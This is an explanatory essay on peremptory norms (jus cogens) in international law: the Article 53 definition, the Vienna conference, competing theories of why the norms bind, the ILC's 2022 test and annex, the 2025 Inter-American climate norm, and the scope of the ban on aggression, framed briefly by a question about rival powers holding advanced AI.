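# Peremptory norms of international law: how rules are entrenched without a world sovereign, and what this shows for a world with advanced AI

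## What peremptory norms are and where the idea came from

A peremptory norm is a rule of international law that states cannot set aside, even when all the states concerned agree to do so. Lawyers also call it *jus cogens*, Latin for "compelling law". The prohibitions of genocide, slavery and torture are standard examples. These norms are exceptions because states make nearly all other international law by agreement, and states that have agreed on a rule can usually agree to drop it or vary it among themselves.

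Countries commonly entrench some of their own rules, which means making them harder to change or set aside than ordinary rules. For example, a parliament that sets tax rates by a bare majority may need two-thirds of its members, or a referendum, to change the right to a fair trial. A court can strike down a statute that conflicts with that right, and the state can enforce the ruling.

International law has no legislature above the states and no police. Its principal court, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), hears disputes only between states that have consented. In *Entrenching international values through positive law*, the legal scholar Erika de Wet (2019) describes international law as traditionally horizontal, a patchwork of treaties and customs made by many sovereign states, with no formal ranking among them. On paper, peremptory norms rank above the other rules. The puzzle is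 where that rank comes from, and what practical effect it has, when no authority above the states can enforce it.

### How states make law and contract out of it

Suppose two states sign a treaty to divide a slave trade. One will take captives from the northern half of a coast and the other from the southern half, and each promises to stay out of the other's waters. A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them because they consented to it. Under the basic rule of treaty law, *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept"), each state would have to keep its promise.

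The other main source of law between states is customary international law, which is unwritten and forms when states generally follow a practice and accept that the law requires it. An ordinary custom does not stop two states from agreeing on a different rule between themselves, so even if a custom against slave trading existed, two states could still agree to allow the trade between them. Such an agreement is called a derogation. The International Law Commission (ILC) is the UN body of legal experts that codifies international law, and Dire Tladi led its study of peremptory norms. In the ILC's *Jus cogens* (2016), he quotes the ICJ, which in 1969 treated it as well understood that states can derogate by agreement from rules of international law, in particular cases or between particular parties. Most derogations are harmless, as when two neighbours prefer a sea boundary different from the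 one the general rules would give them.

A state can also avoid being bound by an ordinary custom if it objects steadily while the custom is forming, which makes it a "persistent objector". If the ban on slave trading were an ordinary custom, the two states in the example could agree to set it aside between themselves, and a third state that had protested from the start would never have been bound by it. If a norm is peremptory, states can neither contract out of it nor escape it by persistent objection.

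International law once lacked that backstop. In *The Antelope* (1825), the United States Supreme Court had to decide the fate of some 280 captives on a slave ship that American officers had seized. Chief Justice John Marshall accepted that the slave trade was contrary to the law of nature, but held that the test of international law was general usage. Some states still traded in slaves and no treaty bound all of them to stop, so the trade broke no international rule. *In Praise of Jus Cogens' Conceptual Incoherence*, an essay in the *McGill Law Journal*, treats the case as the clearest illustration of what international law lost when it came to rest on state practice and agreement alone.

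### The definition in Article 53

Modern discussion of peremptory norms starts from Article 53 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a treaty about how treaties work.

- A treaty is "void" if it clashes with a peremptory norm "at the time of its conclusion". Void means without legal force, so neither slave-trading state could hold the other to the bargain. The date of conclusion counts here; Article 64 deals with older treaties that a new peremptory norm overtakes, and ends them.
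- "For the purposes of the present Convention." The drafters were writing a definition for treaty law only. The ILC has since carried it over to custom, to one-sided promises by states and to the decisions of international organisations.
- "A norm of general international law." The rule has to apply to states at large. A clause that gives one treaty priority over others, such as Article 103 of the UN Charter, does not qualify by itself, because it is a rule among the parties to that treaty.
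- "Accepted and recognized by the international community of States as a whole." States do the accepting, and they must accept the rule's special rank as well as the rule. The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification and legal consequences of peremptory norms* (2022) take "as a whole" to mean a very large and representative majority. Unanimity is unnecessary.
- "A norm from which no derogation is permitted." This is the core of the idea, and it defeats the slave-trade treaty however freely the two governments signed it.
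- It "can be modified only by a subsequent norm" that is itself peremptory and applies to states at large. Peremptory norms can therefore change, though a handful of states cannot change them by private arrangement. A sub-committee of the Asian-African legal body AALCO wanted to keep this clause for exactly that reason: without it, readers might take the article to be rigid.

The definition describes a peremptory norm by its effect but gives no way to identify which norms are peremptory. As de Wet observes, Article 53 doesn't name any norms that have this status or set out a procedure for finding them.

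The ILC went some way towards filling the gap in 2022, when it attached a list to its 23 draft conclusions. The annex contains eight entries:

1. the prohibition of aggression, broadly the unlawful use of armed force by one state against another;
2. the prohibition of genocide;
3. the prohibition of crimes against humanity;
4. the basic rules of international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war;
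5. the prohibition of racial discrimination and apartheid;
6. the prohibition of slavery;
7. the prohibition of torture;
8. the right of self-determination, a people's right to decide its own political status.

The International Law Commission called the list non-exhaustive and included only norms it had described as peremptory in earlier work. The list has only the authority of an expert body, because no conference of states negotiated it.

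### From immoral treaties to the Vienna conference

Roman law already contained the maxim that private agreements cannot alter public law, and nineteenth-century German scholars of Roman law called rules of that kind *jus cogens*. In the eighteenth century, the Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel argued that part of the law of nations was immutable, so states could neither change it by treaty nor release one another from it. He was drawing on natural law, the view that some law follows from reason or morality whatever rulers decide. In the nineteenth century legal positivism displaced this view, and most international lawyers came to hold that states are bound only by what they have in some way agreed to. The German jurist Georg Jellinek still wrote in 1880 that a treaty could fail for moral impossibility, since otherwise states could turn any wrong into law by treaty. Tladi concedes in the report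 that such claims had far more support in scholarly writing than in what states did.

The idea came back after the First World War. *Challenging the Paris Peace Treaties, State Sovereignty, and Western-Dominated International Law* (2018) traces its revival to German-speaking scholars of the 1920s and 1930s who wanted grounds for renouncing the peace treaties of 1919–20. A 1924 book on morality in treaties used the Treaty of Versailles as a leading example of an immoral one. The Austrian jurist Alfred Verdross belonged to this circle, and his article "Forbidden Treaties in International Law" (1937) became the best-known statement of the doctrine. Verdross argued that no legal order can admit treaties that plainly contradict the ethics of its community. He later sat on the International Law Commission and said the article had influenced its drafts.

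Hersch Lauterpacht, a British member of the ILC, proposed a version of the rule in 1953, under which a treaty would be void if performing it involved an act illegal under international law and if the ICJ declared it so. Because states may lawfully vary ordinary custom by treaty, he limited the test to conflict with "overriding principles" that amounted to an international public policy. Gerald Fitzmaurice brought the term *jus cogens* into the drafting in 1958, and Humphrey Waldock's 1963 proposal led to the text that the Commission finished in 1966, which no longer required a court ruling. Mustafa Yasseen, an Iraqi member, remarked that year that no specialist could dispute that an agreement between two states to institute slavery would be void.

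Governments mostly welcomed the draft. Only Luxembourg disapproved of it outright in written comments, arguing that international relations had no authority "capable of imposing on all States standards of international justice and morality". Ceylon thought the international community was too undeveloped to use the concept without further clarification. According to AALCO, it also wanted a procedure for establishing in each case whether a peremptory norm existed.

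The conference met in Vienna in 1968 and 1969, with 103 states at the first session and 110 at the second, according to its Final Act. Socialist and newly independent states gave the article on peremptory norms its strongest support. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Reining in the "Unruly Horse" of Jus Cogens* recounts that many African and Asian governments wanted a way out of unfavourable treaties that colonial powers had imposed on them. Soviet writers had used the doctrine to attack Western economic and military alliances. Western governments worried that the article would make treaties less stable. The American delegate warned against a state escaping its obligations "by suddenly adopting a unilateral idea of jus cogens", and the British delegate wanted a clear means of identifying the norms. Turkey and Australia went further and opposed the article as drafted. Turkey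 thought the whole notion was new, and Australia objected that nobody had supplied a list of the norms or a clear definition.

France was the most prominent opponent, though what it opposed is debatable. Its delegate described the substance of *jus cogens* as what people of all nationalities held sacrosanct. He objected that the draft gave no way to recognise such a rule and provided for no court to control its use. Tladi takes this as support for the principle and criticism of the drafting. The Soviet jurist Grigory Tunkin read the French, British and American comments as politely worded opposition.

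In the bargain that broke the deadlock, the non-aligned states got their articles on peremptory norms and the West got a way to contest abuse of them, as the Australian Institute of International Affairs puts it. Article 66(a) allows a party to a dispute about those articles to take it to the ICJ, unless the parties agree on arbitration. The conference adopted the article on peremptory norms by 87 votes to 8, with 12 abstentions. On 22 May 1969 it adopted the Convention as a whole by 79 votes to 1, with 19 abstentions and only France voting against. The Convention came into force in 1980, and the United Nations now counts 119 parties.

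Open opposition to the concept has since faded. Tladi wrote in 2016 that he knew of no international court case in which a state had denied that peremptory norms exist, even when doing so would have helped the state.

### Why the norms bind: four accounts

Even those who agree that peremptory norms exist have never agreed on why they bind. The oldest explanation is natural law. On this view, some acts are wrong whatever governments decide, so a treaty to commit them cannot create a duty, and the norms need no further source for their superior rank. Parmar and Verma (2025), in *Positivism's Eschewal of Naturalism in Jus Cogens*, still defend this view, treating the norms as an ethical minimum that mainstream international lawyers refuse to recognise as such. But Mary Ellen O'Connell, who defends the approach herself, admits that the content of natural law still seems to depend on the subjective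 opinions of scholars, judges and officials. The approach also fits Article 53 badly, because natural law in the classical sense does not change, whereas the Convention allows for new peremptory norms and for the modification of old ones.

Positivists look instead to the consent of states. On their usual account, a peremptory norm is a super-custom, a rule that states have accepted as law and then accepted again as allowing no derogation. This matches the wording of the treaty much better, but it faces a dilemma set out by the Finnish scholar Martti Koskenniemi. A state might say that it never accepted the ban on slavery as peremptory. If its acceptance is necessary, the norm is no stronger than an ordinary custom or treaty. If its acceptance is unnecessary, then either the majority is legislating for the minority, which conflicts with the equality of sovereign states, or the norm rests on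 morality after all. De Wet reports one reply, that states consented to the process by which a large majority can bind a dissenter. But it remains unclear why a state could not withdraw its consent to that process.

*In Praise of Jus Cogens' Conceptual Incoherence* adds another objection. States can reverse an ordinary custom by practising the opposite and accepting it as law, yet nobody thinks that enough genocides would make genocide lawful. This is a good point, but the essay overstates it by concluding that a peremptory norm is simply here to stay, since Article 53 allows another norm of equal rank to replace it. The super-custom theory still has to explain why mass violation cannot overturn a peremptory norm.

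On a public-order account, peremptory norms are like the rules in national law that void a contract to commit a crime. Arnold McNair, a British judge and scholar of treaties, found it hard to imagine any society whose law set no limit to freedom of contract. The comparison helps identify which rules are likely to qualify, namely those that protect the community as well as the parties. Tladi objects that it does little to explain where the norms get their force. Calling the ban on genocide a rule of public order leaves open whether its force comes from consent or morality.

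The newest of the four is the fiduciary theory of Evan Criddle and Evan Fox-Decent. A fiduciary, such as a trustee or a guardian, holds power over someone else's affairs and must use it for that person's benefit. In their view, a state holds sovereignty on similar terms. A government has no more authority to sell its people into slavery than a guardian has to sell a child, so a treaty to do so exceeds the powers of the governments that sign it. On this theory, peremptory norms are conditions of having sovereignty, and they bind a state whether or not it consents.

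Tladi replies that a duty owed to a state's own people cannot easily explain why peremptory norms prohibit genocide against foreigners, or aggression, which is a wrong between states. Criddle and Fox-Decent's *Fiduciaries of Humanity* partly answers this by making the state a fiduciary for humanity at large as well. But the wider the duty grows, the more it looks like a moral principle about how states should treat people, and the *McGill* essay concludes that the theory is partly natural law under a newer name.

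Courts have not chosen between these accounts. In 1951 the ICJ described genocide as shocking "the conscience of mankind", which sounds like natural law; in 2012 it based the ban on torture on widespread practice and the legal convictions of states. Koskenniemi thinks the two main theories depend on each other, because a moral theory needs public evidence of what morality requires, and a consent theory needs a reason why consent binds. The *McGill* essay argues that the muddle was useful, because lawyers who insisted on consent would have rejected the norms if anyone had presented them openly as natural law. This is conjecture, but the Vienna vote lends it some support, since governments with very different philosophies, and different treaties they hoped to escape, voted for the same text.

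Several powers may one day hold advanced AI with no government above them, and they may want a few prohibitions to bind them all while every other rule stays open to change. Peremptory norms are the closest existing model for such prohibitions. The question is how far their record is evidence that rivals could keep such prohibitions in force, and whether advanced AI would change the conditions that record depends on.

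## How a rule gains peremptory status and how it could be changed

The International Law Commission's 2022 text sets out a method for identifying peremptory norms in its conclusions 4 to 9, to fill the gap that Article 53 left. No office registers peremptory norms, and no state can apply to have a rule added. The method is for people who have to decide whether a rule is peremptory as part of other work, such as a judge hearing a case or a government lawyer checking a draft treaty.

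### The double acceptance test

Anyone who claims that a rule is peremptory must meet a test of double acceptance. They must prove that states accept the rule as general international law, and that states also accept that it allows no derogation and can be changed only by a later rule of the same rank.

"General" here means that the rule has equal force for every state, so a rule that binds only the states of one region cannot be peremptory. Governments were almost unanimous on this point. Most rules that qualify begin as custom. The Commission accepted that treaty provisions and general principles of law could also be a basis for such rules, but admitted that little practice supports either.

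Some claims to peremptory status fail because the rule isn't part of general international law. In *Buell v. Mitchell* (2001), an Ohio death row prisoner argued that the prohibition of the death penalty was a peremptory norm. The federal appeals court counted 61 countries, about 32 per cent, that had completely abolished the penalty. It held that the prohibition was not customary law and so could not be a peremptory norm.

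Other rules are plainly general law, and may be old, universal and well respected, but they are not peremptory because states can agree to derogate from them. For example, nearly every state accepts that a host country may not arrest an ambassador. But two states could agree to let their courts try each other's ambassadors, and few lawyers would call that agreement void.

Showing that a rule is important is not enough to establish that it is peremptory. In conclusion 2, the Commission describes peremptory norms as reflecting fundamental values, applying universally and outranking other rules, but it warns that these features are not criteria and can only support other evidence, not replace it. In a statement on behalf of the drafting committee, *Peremptory Norms of General International Law (Jus Cogens)*, Park (2022) reports that some members wanted to delete conclusion 2 because readers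 might mistake it for an extra test.

Almost anything that reveals a government's view can count as evidence. The Commission lists public statements, legal opinions, diplomatic letters, constitutional provisions, legislation, national court decisions, treaties and UN resolutions. No single item is conclusive. A resolution's weight depends on how many states voted for it and how they explained their votes, and a treaty's on how many states have ratified it and with what reservations. Evidence that states follow a rule is not enough, because the evidence must bear on whether they believe the rule permits no derogation.

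Courts have been less strict in practice and can find a rule peremptory without working through both parts of the test. In 2012 the ICJ decided a case in which Belgium wanted Senegal to try or extradite Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad whom Belgium accused of torture. The ICJ stated that the prohibition of torture had become peremptory. It cited the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the Geneva Conventions, the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, a 1975 General Assembly resolution, the domestic law of almost all states and the regular denunciation of torture in national and international forums. This is strong evidence that states prohibit torture. The ICJ did not separately discuss the other part of the test, whether states also accept that the prohibition allows no derogation. Few people doubt the result, and the Commission uses the ruling as one of its main illustrations.

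### Whose acceptance counts, and how much of it

Only acceptance by states counts towards making a rule peremptory. Canada suggested that the Commission also count acceptance by international and non-governmental organisations, but the Commission declined because, in its view, states still make the law. Other bodies can supply context, and Park mentions the International Committee of the Red Cross as one whose mandate lets it help assess what states accept.

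The opinions of judges and scholars help to establish what states accept, but they are not themselves acceptance. The Commission calls them "subsidiary means". It gives the most weight to the ICJ and less to academic writing and expert bodies, including itself. When a country's supreme court calls a norm peremptory, the ruling is direct evidence of that country's own position. The court's view of what other countries accept is only a subsidiary means, which the Commission advises using with caution.

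The acceptance must come from "a very large and representative majority of States". A simple majority is not enough, but the Commission gives no number. The requirement of a very large majority goes back to the Vienna conference, where the chair of the drafting committee explained that "as a whole" did not mean every state. The Commission added "and representative" in 2022, on Tladi's proposal, to require support across regions, legal systems and cultures. It insists that the assessment is qualitative, not just a count of states.

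Suppose that 165 of the UN's 193 members accept a norm as peremptory and 28 refuse. The norm probably qualifies if the 28 are scattered around the world, but probably not if they make up most of one region or share a legal tradition that hardly any other state follows. The conclusions don't give powerful states more weight than small ones. In principle, then, a peremptory norm could form over the objections of China or the United States, but it's hard to imagine many governments or courts treating it as settled.

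The vagueness matters little where nobody openly dissents, as with genocide or slavery. It can determine whether a newer or more contested norm qualifies, since two honest lawyers could look at the same 165 states and disagree about whether the norm meets the test.

### Why an objector is bound

A persistent objector's exemption lasts only while the state keeps objecting, and under conclusion 14 it ends if the custom becomes peremptory. The International Law Commission derives the second limit from the universal reach and higher rank of peremptory norms. The limit also has a practical reason, because objectors who kept their exemption could lawfully make agreements with each other that the norm forbids between other states.

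Objections still matter before a norm becomes peremptory. Several persistent objectors may be too few to stop a customary rule from forming but enough to show that the community of states "as a whole" does not regard the rule as peremptory. A government that dislikes an emerging norm has reason to find allies early, because its objection alone will not exempt it once the norm is peremptory.

Apartheid South Africa is the usual example. It abstained when the General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, and for decades it maintained that its racial policies were a domestic matter outside the UN's authority. If the prohibition of racial discrimination had been ordinary custom, South Africa would have had as strong a claim as any state to be a persistent objector.

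The ICJ nearly ruled on the claim in the *South West Africa* cases, which Ethiopia and Liberia brought against South Africa over its rule of what is now Namibia. They argued that a norm of non-discrimination bound South Africa, and South Africa denied it. The court dismissed the cases in 1966 without deciding the point, holding that the two applicants had no legal interest of their own in the matter. Judge Kotaro Tanaka argued in dissent that a few dissenting states could not prevent a custom from forming, since that would give each of them a veto. In 1971 the ICJ condemned apartheid in Namibia, but as a violation of the UN Charter, a treaty that South Africa had joined.

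No international court ever held that South Africa had been a persistent objector and had lost its exemption. Other governments refused to treat its objections as an excuse, and many later imposed sanctions. In 1973 the General Assembly adopted a convention against apartheid by 91 votes to 4, with South Africa, Portugal, the United Kingdom and the United States voting against. A state's exemption is supposed to end on the date a prohibition becomes peremptory, but this rule is hard to apply to apartheid because nobody can give that date.

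The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights, which monitors human rights in the Americas, did address the argument directly in *Michael Domingues v. United States* (2002). Domingues was on death row in Nevada for murders he committed at 16. The United States had resisted international bans on executing people for crimes they committed as minors. The Commission replied that the ban was peremptory and that such norms bind states "irrespective of protest, recognition or acquiescence". It relied on treaties, changes in national laws and agreement across political and ideological lines. The United States ended these executions in 2005, when its Supreme Court ruled that they violated the US Constitution.

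### A list compiled without the test

The International Law Commission states that it did not apply its own test, set out in conclusions 4 to 9, when it compiled the list of eight norms in the annex. Doing so would have required a detailed study of many candidate norms, which it considered beyond the scope of the project. Instead, it took the norms and their wording from its earlier work.

In that earlier work, the Commission had expressed very different degrees of confidence. In 1966 it called the Charter's law on the use of force a "conspicuous example" of a peremptory rule. In 2001 it described some norms as "clearly accepted and recognized", but said only that there "seems to be widespread agreement" about others. In 2006 its study group on conflicts between rules of international law referred to the "most frequently cited candidates" for peremptory status. The annex lists norms from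 all these sources together, without indicating which ones the Commission had been surer of.

The wording had varied as well. The 1966 commentary mentioned trade in slaves, one passage of the 2001 commentary mentioned slavery, and another mentioned both. Apartheid sometimes appeared with racial discrimination and sometimes without it. The Commission also left out norms it had once named. In 1966 it had given piracy and the sovereign equality of states as examples, and in 1976 it had treated prohibitions of massive pollution of the atmosphere or the seas as peremptory. It explained that their omission is not evidence against their peremptory status.

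The list is also partly circular as evidence. In 1986 the ICJ cited the Commission's 1966 remark when it discussed the prohibition of force, and the Commission relies on the ICJ's decisions to show which norms are peremptory. Both bodies may be right, but repeating each other adds no evidence of what states accept. A proper study would almost certainly confirm the listing of the prohibitions of genocide and slavery. Its result is less clear for "the basic rules of international humanitarian law", which the Commission listed but did not define.

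### How governments received the conclusions

The Commission asked the General Assembly to annex the conclusions to a resolution, spread them as widely as possible and commend them to states and anyone else who might have to apply them. In *Peremptory norms of general international law (jus cogens)*, resolution 78/109 of 7 December 2023, the Assembly thanked the Commission and took note of the conclusions, but did not annex or commend them. It separately took note of governments' comments on them. In UN usage, to "take note" of a text implies neither approval nor disapproval.

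Delegations had argued over the resolution three weeks earlier in the Sixth Committee, the Assembly's legal committee, which works by consensus. The United Nations' *Upholding Tradition of Consensus, Sixth Committee Concludes Seventy-Eighth Session* records that Mexico's delegate had "never seen such a watered-down resolution" and dissociated Mexico from it. Lebanon, speaking for a group of countries, complained that consensus was turning the opposition of "a vocal minority" into the general will. Slovakia, which had led the negotiations, defended the text as the only one that seemingly irreconcilable delegations could accept.

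The objectors had different complaints. Saudi Arabia thought that "majority" was unclear and that a norm needed the acceptance of all states, which would give every government a veto. China opposed what it saw as a lowering of the criteria. India agreed that peremptory norms outrank others but wanted the list deleted, because it considered some entries poorly defined and the evidence for them unclear. Argentina regretted that the list included self-determination, which it regards as a right of peoples under foreign domination and not of every human community. Morocco complained that the Commission had worked too fast and had inserted the basic rules of humanitarian law without unanimous support.

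The UK Mission to the United Nations' *Explanation of Position* (2023) welcomed the resolution as a fair balance but stated that the conclusions "do not in all respects reflect current law or practice". The United Kingdom considered it essential that anyone using the conclusions read them alongside the views of states.

No one denied in these statements that peremptory norms exist. The disagreement was about the method and the list, so the status of the core prohibitions stayed roughly the same. But the test itself is in an odd position, because the conclusions bind no one and the governments whose acceptance is supposed to create the norms have declined to endorse the method for identifying them.

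### The Inter-American Court's climate norm

In 2025 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights declared a new peremptory norm without using the Commission's method. The Court has seven judges and interprets the main human rights treaties of the Americas. In January 2023 Chile and Colombia had asked it what human rights duties states have in the climate emergency. It received more than 260 written submissions (Inter-American Court of Human Rights, 2025). It answered in Advisory Opinion AO-32/25, which it adopted on 29 May 2025 and released on 3 July.

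The Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *Climate Emergency and Human Rights* (2025) mostly concerns ordinary duties, such as regulating companies and assessing risks, but it also recognises a peremptory prohibition of causing massive and irreversible damage to the environment. In its summary, the Court argues that some human conduct is irreversibly damaging the ecosystems on which life depends, a risk it regards as existential. Every human right, including those that existing peremptory norms protect, depends on a habitable planet. If international law did not categorically forbid such conduct, it would undermine the conditions for enforcing those rights. The Court therefore concluded that the duty to preserve the balance of the ecosystem must be peremptory too.

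The Court based this conclusion on the principle of effectiveness, under which a court should interpret rights and duties so that they achieve their purpose. It added that the protection was necessary, that the values behind it were universal and that the new norm did not contradict existing law. In Columbia Law School's *Jus Cogens and the Climate Crisis*, the international lawyer Markus Gehring lists the Court's examples of the damage it meant, including the irreversible loss of primary forests, massive loss of species, long-lasting toxic pollution and the disruption of the planet's carbon and nitrogen cycles. The Court now treated the norm as existing law, although two years earlier, in *La Oroya v. Peru*, it had called only for the "progressive recognition" of such a norm.

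The judges split four to three on this point, as I-CONnect's *When Climate Reached the Inter-American Court of Human Rights* reports. The dissenters were the Court's president, Nancy Hernández López, and judges Patricia Pérez Goldberg and Humberto Sierra Porto. In an opinion collected in CEJIL's *Votos Opinión Consultiva OC 32* (2025), one dissenter praised the ruling as a precedent for climate justice and then explained the vote against this part of it. DPLF's *Rethinking Law in Times of Climate Tragedy (Part 3)* also finds gaps in the reasoning, including several that Hernández López and Pérez Goldberg had pointed out.

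The obvious gap in the Court's reasoning is that it did not show that a very large and representative majority of states regards this prohibition as closed to derogation, though it referred to a growing international consensus. It inferred the rule's rank from its importance, which the International Law Commission does not allow. Gehring, who supports the ruling, concedes that the Court did not follow the Commission's method, but argues that a threat to human existence justifies a more dynamic reading of the acceptance requirement. He also points to written arguments to the ICJ in which Vanuatu, Burkina Faso, Panama, Ghana, Kiribati and others suggested that some climate or environmental norms were or might be peremptory. These states come from several regions, which makes them somewhat representative, but they are far from a very large majority, and Gehring acknowledges that several other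 states contested the idea outright.

The argument from effectiveness also proves too much. A large nuclear war would destroy the conditions for human rights at least as thoroughly as climate change. Yet in 1996 the ICJ could not decide whether using nuclear weapons would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. If existential risk were enough to make a prohibition peremptory, the court should have been able to answer that question easily.

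The ICJ gave its climate opinion on 23 July 2025, twenty days after the Inter-American Court released its ruling. It found unanimously that states have a customary duty to prevent significant harm to the climate system. It described this duty as *erga omnes*, meaning that states owe it to the international community as a whole and any state may complain of a breach. It neither declared nor rejected a peremptory norm, so the Inter-American ruling lacks support from the court to which the Commission gives most prominence. For now, the climate norm is best described as a proposal backed by a regional court. If states come to accept it, lawyers may later cite the Inter-American opinion, AO-32/25, as the start of that process.

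### How the ban on aggression could be narrowed

To see how the modification clause in Article 53 would work, suppose a group of states wants to narrow the ban on aggression. The UN Charter allows a state to use force in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation. The group wants to add a third case, in which any state could invade another to stop mass killing there, even without the Council's agreement.

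Twenty governments might first try to change the law by signing a treaty that allows each of them to invade any country where mass killing is under way. If the ban on aggression covers such invasions, the treaty is void from the start and gives none of them a right to invade.

They might then try to build a custom. Contrary practice can replace an ordinary custom, but under conclusion 14 a custom that conflicts with a peremptory norm does not come into existence, even if there is a general practice that states accept as law. Each invasion remains a breach, however many came before it.

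The group succeeds only if a very large and representative majority of states accepts the new rule both as law and as peremptory, and the International Law Commission specifies that both must happen at the same time. A new peremptory norm can normally start as ordinary custom and rise in rank later, but one that modifies an existing peremptory norm can't, because it cannot lawfully exist as ordinary custom. In 2019, Tladi and Aniel de Beer applied this reasoning to air strikes on Syria over its alleged use of chemical weapons. If the ban on force is peremptory, they argued, such strikes could not create an exception unless states accepted the exception as peremptory too.

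The new norm would prohibit all force except in self-defence, with the Security Council's authorisation or to stop mass killing, and states would accept that whole prohibition as allowing no derogation. The permission to stop mass killing would then be part of a peremptory rule. Treating the permission as peremptory by itself may seem strange, because states do not usually need protection against giving up a permission.

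States are far from this. NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999 over Kosovo without the Council's authorisation. The following year the Group of 77, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, rejected the "so-called 'right' of humanitarian intervention". The United Kingdom still claimed such a right when it joined air strikes on Syria in 2018, but few other governments have endorsed it as law. Under the Commission's test, opposition from most of the developing world is enough to prevent any change.

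States may be able to change a peremptory norm without first breaking it. In 1966 the Commission thought states would probably modify such a norm through a general treaty, and it did not want the rule on void treaties to prevent this. Nearly all states could negotiate a new text and declare that it replaced the old norm. In 2022 the Commission thought change through custom was more likely. It described the threshold for change as very high and gave no procedure for meeting it.

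There is no agreed case of a peremptory norm being modified in this way. This is only weak evidence that modification is impossible, because the modern doctrine dates only from 1969 and few governments would openly propose to permit genocide or slavery. But since the procedure has never been tried, nobody knows how many states would have to agree, or how a court would recognise when a new norm had replaced the old one.

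### Comparison with constitutions, and the correction of errors

Constitutions entrench rules more precisely. The table compares three constitutions with peremptory norms, counting the UN Charter as a constitution of sorts.

| Rule | What a change requires | Changes so far |
|---|---|---|
| UN Charter, Article 108 | Two thirds of the General Assembly must adopt it, and two thirds of UN members must ratify it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council | Three sets of amendments, adopted in 1963, 1965 and 1971 |
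| US Constitution, Article V | Two thirds of both houses of Congress, or a convention requested by two thirds of the states, must propose it, and three quarters of the states must ratify it | 27 amendments |
| German Basic Law, Article 79(3) | No amendment may affect certain principles, including human dignity, democracy and the federal system | None permitted |
| Peremptory norm | A very large and representative majority of states must accept the new rule both as law and as peremptory | No agreed case |

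Formally, peremptory norms are easier to change than Germany's protected principles, because some route to change exists. No single state can formally block a change to a peremptory norm, whereas an amendment to the UN Charter needs ratification by 129 of the 193 members and can be blocked by China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States alone. This advantage is smaller for the ban on aggression, because the Charter contains its own prohibition of force. States that narrowed the peremptory norm would probably have to amend or reinterpret the Charter as well, and any of the five could veto an amendment.

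The larger difference is that a constitution provides a procedure for amending it. When the 38th American state ratifies an amendment, everyone can see that the threshold has been met. Supporters of a change to a peremptory norm have no text to vote on, no official count and no date from which the new rule applies. A state that acts on the new rule too early breaks the law, and it may not find out until much later, if ever.

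How much this matters depends on the kind of error. If a court or an expert body wrongly calls a rule peremptory, the mistake is easy to correct. States can decline to accept the claim, as they may yet do with the climate norm, and nothing needs modifying because the rule was never peremptory. It is harder to correct the omission of a rule that deserves peremptory status, since the rule has to wait until enough governments recognise that status, but no single state can block it forever.

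The serious problem arises when states really have accepted a norm and later come to regret it. Entrenchment does not guarantee that a rule is good. Article V of the US Constitution, for example, barred any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress prohibit the import of slaves. Unlike that protection, peremptory norms have no expiry date, and a government that wants to show by experiment that a change would work must breach the existing norm.

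Prohibitions such as those on genocide and slavery can reasonably be hard to change. It is hard to think of evidence that would make either practice worth permitting, and easier change would mostly help governments that wanted to commit the acts. The difficulty does more harm when a rule's proper limits depend on circumstances, as the argument over humanitarian intervention shows. A state that finds such a norm too broad will seldom try to modify it, because it is much easier to argue that the norm never covered the conduct in question. Governments can make that argument whether or not they have a good reason for an exception.

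## What the norms prohibit and where agreement ends

Arguing that a norm never covered some conduct is easiest when nobody has settled what the norm covers. The International Law Commission did not try to define the scope, content or application of the norms in its annex, as its commentary acknowledges. Norway's delegate had raised a similar complaint in Vienna in 1968, warning that a text that gave the effects of such rules without defining them might cause serious disputes.

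Most of the norms have a central case that no government defends. No state claims a right to wipe out an ethnic group, to trade in slaves or to conquer a neighbour for its land. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, it told the Security Council that it was acting in self-defence. A government accused of genocide usually denies that it meant to destroy the group, so proof of intent matters a great deal in court. Disagreement begins with less clear-cut cases, and some norms allow much more of it than others.

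### Aggression

Governments took decades to define aggression. A League of Nations committee gave up in the 1920s, and in 1945 the drafters of the UN Charter rejected proposals for a definition, partly because modern warfare made it hard to cover every case. The Soviet Union proposed a definition in 1950, but the International Law Commission's rapporteur concluded that aggression "by its very essence, is not susceptible of definition". Three special committees failed to agree on a text before a fourth succeeded (Elizabeth Wilmshurst, *Definition of Aggression*, 2008). The General Assembly adopted it by consensus in December 1974.

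The UN General Assembly's *Definition of aggression* (1974) covers a state's use of armed force against another state's sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other way inconsistent with the UN Charter. Its examples include invasion, bombardment, blockade and the sending of armed bands. A state's first use of force in breach of the Charter is prima facie evidence of aggression, but the Security Council may decide that it was not aggression, for instance because the incident was too minor. The Council may also treat acts outside the list as aggression.

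The negotiators reached agreement partly by trimming the text. Coastal states feared that the clause on attacking another country's fleets would make them aggressors for protecting their fish stocks, so the Assembly's legal committee added a note to its report to reassure them. The clause on armed bands was harder to agree on. Earlier proposals covered a state that organised or supported such groups, but the final text covers a state that sends them or has "substantial involvement" in sending them. Wilmshurst notes that many delegations then explained how they interpreted the words they had accepted.

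The change mattered in 1986, when the ICJ ruled on American support for the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held that the clause on armed bands reflected customary law. It found that the United States had used force unlawfully by arming and training the contras, but it did not regard supplying weapons to rebels as an armed attack. A government can therefore break the ban on force by fighting a long war through rebels, without clearly committing any of the listed acts of aggression.

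Whether such a proxy war breaches a peremptory norm depends on whether the norm bans all unlawful force or only aggression. The International Law Commission's 1966 example of a peremptory norm covered the Charter's whole law on the use of force, but by 2001 the Commission was referring to aggression. Austria (2022) told the General Assembly that the wider prohibition is peremptory. Dire Tladi, an ICJ judge, argues in the *Declaration of Judge Tladi* (2024) that listing the ban on aggression as peremptory does not imply that the wider ban is not. He knew of only one state, Morocco, that had questioned the peremptory status of the ban on force. James Green was more sceptical in *Questioning the Peremptory Status of the Prohibition of the Use of Force* (2011), though he granted that an overwhelming majority of scholars disagreed with him.

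The exceptions to the ban on the use of force create one difficulty. Self-defence is part of the rule and open to every state, so it is not a derogation. But if self-defence helps define the peremptory rule, any argument about the limits of self-defence is also an argument about what the rule prohibits.

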